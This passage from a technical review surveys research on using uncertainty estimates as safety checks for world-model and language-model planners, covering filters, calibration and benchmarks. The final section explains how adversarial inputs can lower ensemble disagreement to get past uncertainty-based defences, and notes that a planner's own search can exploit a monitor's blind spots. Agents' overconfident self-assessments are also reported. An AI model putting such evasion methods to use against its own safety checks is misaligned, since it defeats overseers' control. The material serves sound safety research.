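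Ensemble disagreement at each step contains no information about L, or about whether successive errors cancel. Suppose a model predicts how far a Jenga tower leans, each step adds an error of 0.1 degrees, and L is 1. After 50 steps, the prediction is off by 5 degrees if the errors all point the same way, but typically by about 0.7 degrees if their directions are random. The disagreement at each step could be the same in both cases, so adding it up wouldn't distinguish them.

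An L below 1 can make disagreement misleading, even though it looks like the safest case. Suppose a real tower stays at a lean of 8 degrees, but the model predicts that the lean will halve at every step because it has seen almost only upright towers. Suppose also that the ensemble's disagreement is proportional to the predicted lean, because upright towers are familiar.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
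|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real lean (degrees) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Imagined lean (degrees) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Error (degrees) | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Disagreement | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The bound holds here. The model's one-step error at the real lean is 4 degrees and L is 0.5, so the total error can't exceed 8 degrees. But the error grows while the disagreement falls, because the planner computes the disagreement at the imagined state, which resembles the model's training data.

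### Imagined rollouts that return to familiar states

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found this pattern in the recurrent state-space model, the type of world model behind the Dreamer family of agents and the Jenga robot. They trained it on camera images of four simulated tasks, one in which a cart had to swing up a pole and three in which a body with legs had to run or hop. They trained five agents per task from different random seeds, and tested versions of the model with continuous and categorical latent variables. They also trained an ensemble of five networks alongside each world model to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action.

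A latent state can't be compared directly with a physical one, so Berger and colleagues trained a decoder to estimate the body's position from the latent state. They then replayed each rollout's actions in the simulator from the same physical state and measured the average distance between the decoded and simulated positions. The decoder barely affected how well the agents learned. Its estimates were imperfect, so the measured distance includes some decoding error.

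For each agent, they took the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. They ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state, for a total across agents of 500 rollouts per task for each kind of start. The model received no new images during these rollouts, as in planning. For comparison, they also ran rollouts in which the model received a new image at every step and predicted only one step ahead.

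From an unfamiliar start, an imagined rollout typically went as follows:

1. The five networks disagree about the first transition, so uncertainty is high.
2. The world model predicts a next state that is more like its training data than the real next state is.
3. The agent chooses an action that suits the imagined state, so the next transition is more familiar too.
4. The networks soon agree as closely as they do in a rollout from a familiar start.
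5. The simulated body, following the same actions, is somewhere else, and the distance between the two keeps growing.

Berger and colleagues call this an attractor effect, because the rollouts are drawn towards parts of the latent space that the training data cover well. The error also grew in rollouts from familiar states, while disagreement stayed low and flat. When the model received new images, its predictions from familiar states remained accurate, and those from unfamiliar states improved as the images corrected the latent state.

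Across 1,000 starting states for each agent, the rewards predicted in imagined rollouts were consistently higher than those the simulator gave for the same actions. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar states were often ones in which the agent was doing well, which is plausible because a trained agent spends much of its time in such states. For a planner that maximises V(g) − λU(g), V(g) is then too high and U(g) too low, and both errors inflate the goal's score. Raising λ doesn't help if U(g) is no higher for a bad rollout than for a good one.

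Disagreement within an ensemble of ReLU networks can grow without bound on inputs far from the training data, but the ensemble never receives such inputs if the world model keeps returning to familiar latent states.

The evidence for the attractor is weaker than that for the gap between uncertainty and error. The attractor evidence comes from plots that compress the latent space to two dimensions and show the average direction of movement with arrows, using only the best training run for each task. Berger and colleagues describe these plots as observations "rather than definitive findings". For contrast, they plotted a physical-state model of a similar running task, and the model's predictions became unstable from an unfamiliar start.

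Some of the fall in disagreement would probably have occurred without an attractor, because Berger and colleagues picked unfamiliar states on which the ensemble's disagreement was extreme, and extreme readings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This effect can't explain why the error grew or why disagreement stayed flat from familiar starting states. The selection also leaves out any unfamiliar states that the ensemble failed to detect, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often such failures occur.

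Both versions of the world model belong to the same family. *Towards Safe World Models* describes five families, including models that predict only what is needed for planning and models of objects in three-dimensional space. Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause is the variational method used to train the latent state, and that a better uncertainty measure alone wouldn't remove it.

### UNISafe

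UNISafe, a safety filter by Seo and colleagues, uses the same type of world model and a similar ensemble, yet its uncertainty measure prevented many failures. Seo and colleagues designed the filter for rollouts like the one in which the simulated car jumps out of a forbidden region. It scores each imagined transition by the Jensen-Rényi divergence among the ensemble's predictions.

The filter's threshold comes from conformal prediction. For the Jenga robot, Seo and colleagues calculated the 90th percentile of uncertainty across the steps of each of 30 held-out trajectories, then set the threshold to the 28th smallest of these 30 values. This gives at least a 90% chance that at most 10% of the steps in a new trajectory of the same kind will exceed the threshold. Using each trajectory's highest uncertainty instead would have extended the guarantee to every step, but it made the threshold so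 high that the filter missed many unfamiliar transitions. Both methods guarantee a limit on false alarms, but not on how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses.

To decide whether an action is safe, the filter gives every imagined state a margin

m = min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)},

where ℓ is negative if a classifier recognises a failure, u is the uncertainty of the transition into the state, ε is the threshold and κ is a positive constant. The margin is therefore negative for a recognised failure or an uncertain transition. The safety value of a state is then

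V = min{m, highest V that any action can reach next}.

V is the worst margin the robot will encounter even if it acts as safely as possible. If every available action leads through an uncertain transition, V is negative, and low-uncertainty steps afterwards can't raise it. Seo and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate V from imagined rollouts of up to 20 steps for the car and 30 for the robot arms, using a slightly discounted version of the formula.

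#### Detecting a region the car never visited

The first test used the thousand safe drives that never entered the forbidden region. Because the car's true dynamics are simple, Seo and colleagues could calculate exactly which states were unsafe and compare several uncertainty measures:

| Uncertainty measure | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised | Drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
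| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 93.1% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Variance of the ensemble's predictions | 88.8% | 97.2% | 93.8% |
| Variance from an ensemble inside the world model | 84.6% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| Largest noise level any member predicts | 78.5% | 88.1% | 79.0% |
| Density of states and actions | 98.1% | 87.7% | 76.9% |
| Density of states alone | 99.3% | 56.2% | 64.0% |

All three forms of ensemble disagreement did well here. The largest predicted noise level, the estimator *MOPO* uses, did much worse. The density of states alone missed 44% of the unsafe states.

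In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and Seo and colleagues varied how much the data revealed about it. They started with a thousand expert drives that never came dangerously close and added random drives, some of which did. The score is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states recognised:

| Random drives added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
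| Filter without uncertainty | 50% | 79% | 84% | 75% | 97% | 97% |
| UNISafe | 84% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 97% | 97% |

With no dangerous examples, the filter without uncertainty did no better than guessing. With 500 random drives, the classifier's training data included enough failures that uncertainty added nothing. An uncertainty measure is therefore most useful when the unsafe states are unfamiliar, as the safety argument assumes. Uncertainty also helped mainly in difficult situations. With 50 random drives, UNISafe kept the car safe from 82% of 181 starting positions that pointed it towards the obstacle, compared with 63% for the other filter. Across all of the roughly 10,000 safe starting positions, UNISafe kept the car safe from 97%, and the other filter from 98%.

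#### Plucking a block from a stack

The next task was harder and used camera images. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 attempts, both good and bad, and tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

| | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
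| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty filter trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with state-and-action density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| UNISafe with largest noise level | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe with ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

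With its usual uncertainty measure, UNISafe halved the failure rate relative to no filter and cut it by a third relative to a filter that ignores uncertainty. It overrode 38% of actions. Using ordinary ensemble variance instead led to slightly fewer failures, but over a quarter of attempts timed out. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the variance mixing aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. The filter trained only on successes treated every failure as unfamiliar and still failed in 28% of attempts, so uncertainty was a poor substitute for training on recorded failures.

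In a harder version, the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. The failure rate was 52% without a filter, 49% with the filter that ignores uncertainty and 22% with UNISafe. With a different controller, trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations, the rates were 58%, 62% and 31%. UNISafe greatly reduced failures with both controllers, but failure rates of 20–30% are still far from never choosing an unsafe action.

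The same task provides a rare comparison between a penalty and a threshold. Seo and colleagues trained a controller with LOMPO, a method that learns from a fixed dataset, and subtracted the Jensen-Rényi divergence, with a weight of 0.5, from the reward at each imagined step. The controller failed in 63% of ordinary attempts and 95% of hard ones. Adding the UNISafe filter to the same controller cut these rates to 26% and 36%. Seo and colleagues conclude that a soft penalty isn't enough for safety. The results support this for a weight of 0.5, but the paper reports no other positive weight, and a stronger penalty might have done better.

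#### The Jenga tower

On the real robot, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had knocked the tower over. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the filter that ignores uncertainty and in 8% with UNISafe, which overrode 19% of the actions. This is strong evidence that the filter can interrupt bad actions on real hardware. It doesn't test the filter against a planner that keeps searching for ways past it, because a replayed sequence doesn't change in response to the filter.

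A separate demonstration is relevant to safe but unfamiliar goals. When the target block had a new colour, the model's uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the filter worked normally. When the scene looked very different from the training data, uncertainty exceeded the threshold even for the filter's fallback action, and the robot stopped. So a change that a person would notice immediately doesn't always raise the model's uncertainty above the threshold.

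Seo and colleagues list several limits besides the lack of a guarantee on failures. The method assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing disturbs it. Predictions can be wrong even for familiar transitions. Because the ensemble is separate from the world model, its members may agree on a transition that the world model gets wrong. All the Jenga tests used the same arrangement of blocks, and the filter can't protect a tower built differently, although it can detect that such a tower is unfamiliar.

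### Why one uncertain step can be enough

According to both studies, imagined states tend to look familiar even after the model's predictions have gone wrong, which is why the density of states alone worked so badly in the car test. UNISafe scores transitions instead, but the ensemble in *Biased Dreams* did too, so this choice alone doesn't explain the different results.

Berger and colleagues compared the disagreement at each step with the total error accumulated by then, and found that disagreement did not grow as fast as the error. UNISafe, by contrast, needs only one transition above the threshold before the failure. In the leaning tower example, disagreement fell from 8 to 0.5 over four steps. With a threshold of 5, a filter that keeps the highest value raises the alarm immediately. A planner that used only the final step would get 0.5, and one that averaged over 50 steps would get about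 0.3.

Taking the highest value doesn't help when no step stands out, as in the rollouts that began from familiar states. UNISafe avoids part of this problem because it receives new camera images as the robot moves and scores each proposed action from the latest observed state. Berger and colleagues found that predictions were much more accurate with new images at every step. UNISafe's longer-range judgement is more vulnerable, because the network that estimates V learned from imagined rollouts. If a rollout returns to familiar states without an uncertain step, the network learns that a dangerous situation is safe.

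A planner that compares distant goals has to compute U(g) before new images arrive. There is therefore considerably better evidence for using ensemble disagreement in a filter that vetoes the next action than in a planner that chooses among goals 50 steps away.

### Tests on other models

*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with the flat uncertainty in *Biased Dreams*. Its agents also use a recurrent state-space model with an ensemble of five predictors, but average disagreement rose steadily with the length of the imagined rollout on all four benchmarks. Two differences might explain this. The ensemble predicts the encoding of the next camera image instead of the next latent state, and the agents receive a bonus for exploring places where the ensemble disagrees, which changes the training data.

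The method discards suspicious rollouts before the agent learns from them. A step is suspicious if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the average at the same depth, and a rollout is discarded if at least a quarter of its steps are suspicious. In simulated motorway driving, agents with both the bonus and the filter travelled 502 metres on average, compared with 391 metres for the standard agent. The filter alone also improved results, so the disagreement must contain some information about which rollouts to trust.

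This is weaker evidence about safety. Crash intensity rose from 2,449 to 3,064 but stayed about the same per metre travelled. Liu and colleagues also report rewards and driving behaviour but don't compare disagreement with the size of the model's errors. Average disagreement could rise with rollout depth even if disagreement didn't distinguish accurate rollouts from inaccurate ones at the same depth.

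Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, made that comparison on a different architecture, the world model DINO-WM. It uses a fixed vision network to describe each image and a smaller network that learns to predict the next description. The task is to push a T-shaped block across a flat surface. They trained three predictors and used a decoder to convert predictions into block positions, so they could measure errors in pixels.

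Disagreement ranked the physical errors fairly well for a single step on familiar data, with a rank correlation of 0.56, but its ranking was close to chance over imagined rollouts of up to 50 steps. So the gap between one-step and whole-rollout uncertainty also occurs outside recurrent state-space models.

They then changed the environment partway through each of 200 rollouts. The predictors received real images throughout and predicted only one step ahead, which should have made the change as easy as possible to detect. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the same rollout without the change. The middle column shows how far the prediction was from the actual image.

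| Change | Physical error | Error against the next image | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor becomes slippery | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| The pusher starts to grip the block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Something shoves the block 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the physical error nearly tripled while the disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm with a 5% false alarm rate went off in only 2% of these rollouts, less often than before the change. No measure could have anticipated the shove, but disagreement was still lower than normal two steps later, when the displaced block was visible in the images. Changing the lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. Khan and Šiljak consider disagreement a fair estimate of difficulty but a poor way to detect novelty.

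Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to how the predictors use their inputs, which are the last three images and the pusher's position and speed. By altering these inputs, they found that the predictors use the block's position but ignore how the block responded to earlier pushes, which is what would reveal a slippery floor. All three ensemble members ignore this response, so a slippery floor doesn't make their predictions disagree. In the maze with the added block, the world model's latent state had lost the important information, but here the predictors receive it and don't use it. Khan and Šiljak therefore expect that adding more varied members to the ensemble wouldn't help.

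The ensemble was small and lightly trained, with about 5% of the training steps of the published DINO-WM model and more than twice its one-step error. The published model also ignored how the block responded, so the short training doesn't explain that part of the result. Disagreement among better-trained predictors might still be more informative in other situations. Khan and Šiljak also describe an audit by Vakalis of five predictors built on the same kind of fixed vision network. Disagreement ranked future errors in the image descriptions well when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, with a correlation of 0.68. With random actions the correlation was 0.03, which is too close to zero to show whether there was any relationship. Disagreement may therefore be least informative for planners that draw random candidate actions, as many do.

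## Experiments on language-model planners

A language-model planner turns an instruction such as "put the knife down" into a list of actions written as text. Many such planners have no separate world model, so there are no predicted states to compare across an ensemble, and uncertainty has to be measured from the text.

### Getting an uncertainty measure from text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole plan, and U(g) can be defined as its negative logarithm. This measure depends heavily on the plan's length. If every token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token plan has a probability of 35% and a twenty-token plan 12%, even if both describe the same actions. Dividing the logarithm by the number of tokens reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove it, according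 to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

Another method draws several answers and measures how much they agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, then computes the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten sampled plans leave a knife on the table and three put it in a drawer, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten leave it on the table, the entropy is zero. Plans are harder to group than answers, because plans that sound alike may have different consequences. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since ten samples at each of 50 steps take 500 generations. Repeating a whole run may be impossible if the first run deleted a file or sent a message.

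Asking the model how confident it is takes the least computation of any method, adding about a line of text per step. It also works with commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* cites evidence that training on human feedback can make these statements less reliable and more overconfident.

None of the three methods isolates epistemic uncertainty. The standard formula measures it as disagreement among models, so for a single deployed language model it gives zero and treats missing knowledge as randomness. Some researchers work around this by training several small sets of add-on weights for one model and using the resulting versions as an ensemble. Separating missing knowledge from randomness matters because an agent should ask about an ambiguous request but look up a fact it lacks.

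### Predicting which tasks will fail

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* also tests the confidence that agents state while working on tasks. In one experiment, an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B had up to six steps to answer each of 300 questions by searching for facts. In another, agents based on Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B had up to 50 steps to complete household tasks in a simulator called ALFWorld. The researchers analysed 512 runs of the Qwen3.5-9B agent and 416 of the Llama agent. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in its current action and its estimated probability of completing the whole task.

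The researchers compared three predictors of success. One was the stated probability of success, and another was the product of all the step confidences so far. The third was a simple formula that used only the step number and nothing the agent wrote. AUROC here is the probability that a step from a successful run gets a higher score than a step from a failed one:

| | Search questions, Qwen2.5-32B | Household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | Household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B |
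|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66% | 51% | 32% |
| Stated probability of success | 0.591 | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.630 | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Step number alone | 0.562 | 0.755 | 0.768 |

In the household tasks, the step number was the best predictor, because successful runs tended to finish early while failed ones continued towards the limit. The product of the step confidences ranked the Qwen agent's runs about as well, probably in part because a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every step. The Llama agent's stated probability was worse than guessing, since it was higher for the failed run in about 71% of pairs.

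On the search questions, the model's stated probability of success ranked runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference could be chance. When the researchers repeated these questions with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of its confidence signals ranked runs better than the step number did, though its stated probability of success was too high at every step.

In all four tests, overconfidence grew as the run went on. The Qwen agent's stated probability of completing a household task was 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. For the Llama agent, it was 30 points too high early and 83 points too high late.

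The agents were also confident when they first went wrong. ALFWorld includes an expert planner that can calculate how far the agent is from its goal, so the researchers could find the first step that increased this distance. For Qwen, this step came about a third of the way through the run, and the agent's average stated confidence in it was 86%. For Llama, it came about a fifth of the way through, with an average confidence of 84%. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later recovered the lost distance. But only 10% of the Qwen runs and 8% of the Llama runs went on to succeed, because the agents had used too many steps recovering.

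Combining step confidences into one number for a goal is difficult because the steps may not be independent, and the same problem arises when adding up disagreement along a rollout. Suppose two steps both succeed if a hidden coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated and the product is 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the task never succeeds, but the product is still 25%. In the Qwen agent's household runs, multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs completed those steps without an error.

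Recalibration can make a measure look accurate even when it can't predict which runs will fail. A correction fitted to the Llama agent's stated probabilities reduced the calibration error from 0.65 to below 0.001. But the corrected measure gave almost the same probability to every run, close to the average success rate, so it didn't distinguish the runs that would fail (its AUROC was 0.498, where 0.5 is chance).

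These experiments did not cover token probabilities or agreement among sampled answers. They counted only wrong answers and unfinished tasks as failures, so they did not test whether any measure of uncertainty rises when the goal is unsafe.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A planner's uncertainty is useful only if the planner acts on it, for example by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with questions of fact in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

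incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted),

or how often a model gives a wrong answer among the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

The rate varies widely among the leading models. In November 2026, it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In late October, the firm's figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and, at high effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The test's results page lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort, so the effort setting can apparently make a large difference. The rate can also differ widely between models from the same developer. On an older set of questions, it was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September.

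A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. A high rate also doesn't always mean many wrong answers, because the rate excludes the questions a model gets right. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59% gives about 12 wrong answers, while one that answers 10 correctly and has a rate of 15% gives about 14.

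The test covers facts, not goals. A model that gives no answer when it is uncertain about the date of a court ruling might still propose a dangerous plan, because it may have no uncertainty about how to carry out the plan.

### Dangerous plans in ordinary words

A harmful instruction can be familiar to a language model. A command that deletes every file in a folder appears in countless manuals and programs. A model trained on them would probably give the command a high probability, write it in every sample and state high confidence in it. This confidence would be justified, because the command's effect is easy to predict. But however familiar the command is, it is harmful if the folder holds the only copy of someone's work.

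Refusing such a request therefore depends on training about harm, such as examples where the right response is to decline. That training may make refusal as predictable as obedience was before, so uncertainty can be low in either case. The recorded Jenga collapses raised the same problem because the model predicted them well.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* of a harmless instruction that can be carried out unsafely. A person tells a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table completes the task but lets the child reach it, while putting it in a drawer and closing the drawer completes the task safely. The wording and actions are all ordinary, so a check for harmful-sounding instructions would not flag the request.

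Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, DESPITE, contains 12,279 such tasks, built from household planning benchmarks, hospital records of injuries and a database of social norms. Each task gives the language model a formal description of the situation, the available actions and the goal. The description includes facts that imply a danger, such as a child being near the table, but not the rule that makes an action dangerous. A program then executes the model's plan symbolically to check whether the plan reaches the goal and whether any action triggers the hidden rule, so no other language model has to judge the result.

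Zhang and colleagues ran 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. For three of the best planners, the results were:

| | Plans that reach the goal | Plans that reach the goal dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 28–29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning | 99.3% | 43.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached the goal in more than 90% of tasks, but over half of its working plans were dangerous. These results show that a model can be almost perfect at planning and still miss many dangers. They don't estimate how often a current planner would be dangerous in ordinary use, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and the researchers chose tasks that a panel of seven models had found difficult.

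To separate the ability to plan from the ability to avoid danger, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model's actions avoided the danger, whether or not the plan would have worked. Among 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of working plans by about 27 percentage points but the share that avoided danger by only 4.5. The share of tasks completed safely was close to the product of the two shares. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

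Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to reach the goal in only 0.4% of tasks, but 28–29% of its plans reached the goal dangerously. An uncertainty measure that perfectly predicted planning failure would flag the 0.4% and none of these dangerous plans.

Irrelevant detail in task descriptions also made plans less safe. When the researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the descriptions of 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini still reached the goal almost every time, but the share of its plans that avoided danger fell by 24 percentage points. Models had more trouble avoiding breaches of privacy and social norms than physical dangers, although the tasks involving such breaches required shorter plans on average.

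Neither study directly measured uncertainty on unsafe goals, because the agent experiments recorded confidence but included no such goals, and DESPITE has no metric for uncertainty. An experiment could fill this gap by recording token probabilities, agreement among samples and stated confidence for every DESPITE plan, then comparing the dangerous and safe plans among those that reach the goal. If the measures didn't differ between the two groups, no penalty or threshold based on them could distinguish dangerous plans from safe ones. There is not yet evidence that language-model uncertainty rises on unsafe goals, and the knife example gives a reason to doubt that it does.

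### KnowNo and asking for help

Ren and colleagues introduced KnowNo, the planner that asks for help when several candidate actions remain plausible, before these studies, in the 2023 paper *Robots that ask for help*. Its conformal coverage guarantee is that the set of remaining actions includes a correct one at a chosen rate in new situations exchangeable with the calibration ones.

The calibration data determine which plans count as correct. If the labels count any plan that puts down a knife as correct, a language model that assigns 97% probability to the table and 3% to the drawer may leave only the table in the prediction set, and the robot then acts without asking. Labels that account for the child would help, but because coverage is an average, the set could still exclude the drawer in every situation with a child if such situations were rare enough.

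Later planners changed how the robot decides whether to ask. Introspective planning prompts the model to assess its own uncertainty and choose between acting and asking. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) replaces the single uncertainty score with separate scores for ambiguity, references to things that don't exist, and contradictions with the robot's map. A language model assigns these scores before planning starts.

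If someone tells a home robot to go to a piano that isn't there, the instruction might score 0.9 for nonexistent objects and zero for the other two problems. With a weight of 0.4 on the first score, the overall risk is 0.36, which would only make the robot ask for clarification. Sobczak and colleagues therefore make the robot reject any instruction that scores above 0.8 for nonexistent objects, whatever its overall risk. Their benchmark tests whether an instruction matches the home, not whether following it is dangerous. The knife instruction would pass all three checks if the map included the knife and the table.

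Uncertainty can also be used to decide when a language model should start planning. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, by Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), an agent follows a fast control policy until the policy's epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold, then waits briefly for a plan from a small language model. The program checks safety separately from the uncertainty measure, by simulating each plan under hand-written rules and rejecting any that breaks a safety constraint. On a small grid of slippery ice, this method raised the average reward from 0.64 for the control policy alone to 0.93.

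### A safety theorem for any planner

A robot near the Moon's south pole can't always consult a person, because Earth can stay below the horizon for nearly two weeks. Even when Earth is visible, a request takes about five minutes, mostly for the controllers' review. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated rover designed for these conditions, which repairs equipment and delivers cargo. A language model proposes the rover's actions, but the paper's safety theorem requires no assumptions about the model or its uncertainty.

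The theorem concerns irreversible actions, and the rover can take two. Removing a module from a powered unit permanently damages the connector, and handing over cargo locks it in place. Each action has preconditions, such as permission from Earth or an empty destination. A program called the executor records every precondition as true, false or undecided, based on trusted survey data and measurements. Neither the language model's output nor the outpost's inventory, which may be wrong, can change this record.

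The executor allows a reversible action unless it has determined that a precondition is false. It allows an irreversible action only if it has determined that every precondition is true. If any of these is undecided, the executor searches for the set of measurements that would settle it before any deadline and uses the fewest resources. If no such set exists, the rover stops.

No irreversible action takes place with a false precondition. The record starts out correct and each accurate measurement keeps it correct, so any precondition it marks as true is true when the action starts. This proof doesn't depend on the planner, so it holds even for one that invents facts or proposes the worst possible action.

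Huang and colleagues instead have to assume that observations are sound. Every conclusive measurement must be correct, an action must change only what its description lists, and nothing may change between the last reading and the action. An engineer can test sensors before a mission much more easily than test every plan a language model might write.

#### Comparing three acting rules

Huang and colleagues compared their rule with one that verifies every precondition of every action and one that acts unless it knows a precondition is false. A hazardous action means an irreversible one with a false precondition. The first row comes from 21,000 simplified trials per rule with accurate observations, and the others from 27 runs per rule in a detailed physics simulation:

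| | Verify before irreversible actions | Verify before every action | Act unless known false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a hazardous action | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Missions completed | 25 of 27 | 25 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Median mission time | 991 seconds | 1,098 seconds | 801 seconds |
| Median number of physical actions | 24 | 32 | 21 |

Verifying before irreversible actions was enough to prevent the hazards. Also verifying before reversible ones took longer and sometimes left the rover stuck. In 328 of the 21,000 trials, the rover that had to verify everything reached the limit on calls to the planner, nearly always while it was unsure whether it was holding something or what the item was. It needed an empty gripper to read a serial plate, but it couldn't put an item down until it had verified the preconditions for doing so. No trial with Huang and colleagues' rule ended this way. The trials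 included cases where every entry in the inventory was false and cases where the researchers corrupted every plan with an irreversible action, by moving that action to the front or deleting the measurements before it.

The language model proposed unverified irreversible actions 19 times on its own across the 58 detailed runs with Huang and colleagues' rule, and the researchers inserted four more. The executor withheld all 23. In 36 runs with the rule that allows an action unless a precondition is known to be false, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, eight of which were hazardous. In six of the eight, the rover tried to hand over cargo at an occupied destination, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover couldn't pick it up.

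The extra caution usually took little time. In 17 of 19 cases, the measurements before an irreversible action took 5.7 seconds, the time needed to read a serial plate. In the other two, the rover had to put an item down and pick it up again, which took over two and a half minutes.

#### When observations fail

To test the assumption about observations, Huang and colleagues reversed a random share of the sensor readings in the simplified trials. Their rule allowed no hazardous action in 5,000 trials with error rates from 0.1% to 2%. It allowed hazardous actions in 2 of 1,000 trials at an error rate of 5% and in 4 of 1,000 at 10%. The safety guarantee no longer holds once readings can be wrong, but hazardous actions remained rare. One reason is that a wrong reading matters only if it settles whether a precondition of an irreversible action is met.

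In the detailed simulation, 0.72% of readings were wrong, which is within the range that produced no hazards. The rate varied between sensors, from 0.57% for serial plates to 4.7% for readings of what the rover was holding. The trials also made errors independent, but a shadow that hides the same part of the scene from every camera could make several readings wrong together. Huang and colleagues list low-angle shadows and correlated visual errors for further testing.

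The executor handles inconclusive readings better than wrong ones. When a camera can't see whether an item has landed in the right place, the result is "undecided" and the executor requires another measurement before an irreversible action. Of the 2,033 trials in which the more permissive rule led to a hazardous action, an inconclusive reading had left a precondition undecided in 616, and the rover had never checked the precondition in 1,405.

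This is a much narrower use of uncertainty than a number U(g) for a whole goal. The executor only has to track which specific facts it hasn't verified, whether or not the plan is familiar. But someone has to list those facts and decide which actions are irreversible. Putting a knife on a table would count as reversible under Huang and colleagues' definition, because the robot can pick it up again. The executor would allow the action unless an engineer had listed "no child can reach the table" as a precondition and required the robot to verify it.

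## Attacks on uncertainty and the effect of the planner's own search

Huang and colleagues' safety theorem holds even for a planner that proposes the worst possible action. The error rates of a learned uncertainty measure give no such worst-case guarantee, because researchers usually measure them on inputs chosen without regard to the measure's mistakes. An attacker looks for those mistakes on purpose, and a planner can also find them by searching many candidates for the one with the highest score.

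### How a small change to an input lowers uncertainty

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model makes a mistake. Some researchers proposed using uncertainty as a defence, since altered images often had unusually high uncertainty. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes one such defence, which rejected 96% of adversarial images at a false alarm rate of 1%. Other researchers then designed an attack that also lowered the uncertainty. It got past the defence 98% of the time, but needed unusually large changes to the images.

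A network's uncertainty usually varies smoothly with every number in its input, so an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which way to nudge each one. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1, and changing any one by 0.03 moves the uncertainty by 0.0003. If the attacker changes them all in the directions that lower the uncertainty, it falls by about 0.92, which is a large drop if uncertainty is measured as entropy over ten classes, where the maximum is 2.3. Changing them in random directions typically moves the uncertainty by only about 0.017, because most of the effects cancel.

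Ledda and colleagues attacked only the uncertainty, without trying to cause a wrong prediction. Their most effective attack pushes all the sampled predictions towards the class they already favour, so the answer stays the same while the disagreement disappears. They tested Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of five networks and DUQ on CIFAR-10 photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. The ensemble and the networks trained with dropout started with similar variance, but it fell to around 0.000001 for the ensemble and around 0.0001 for the dropout networks.

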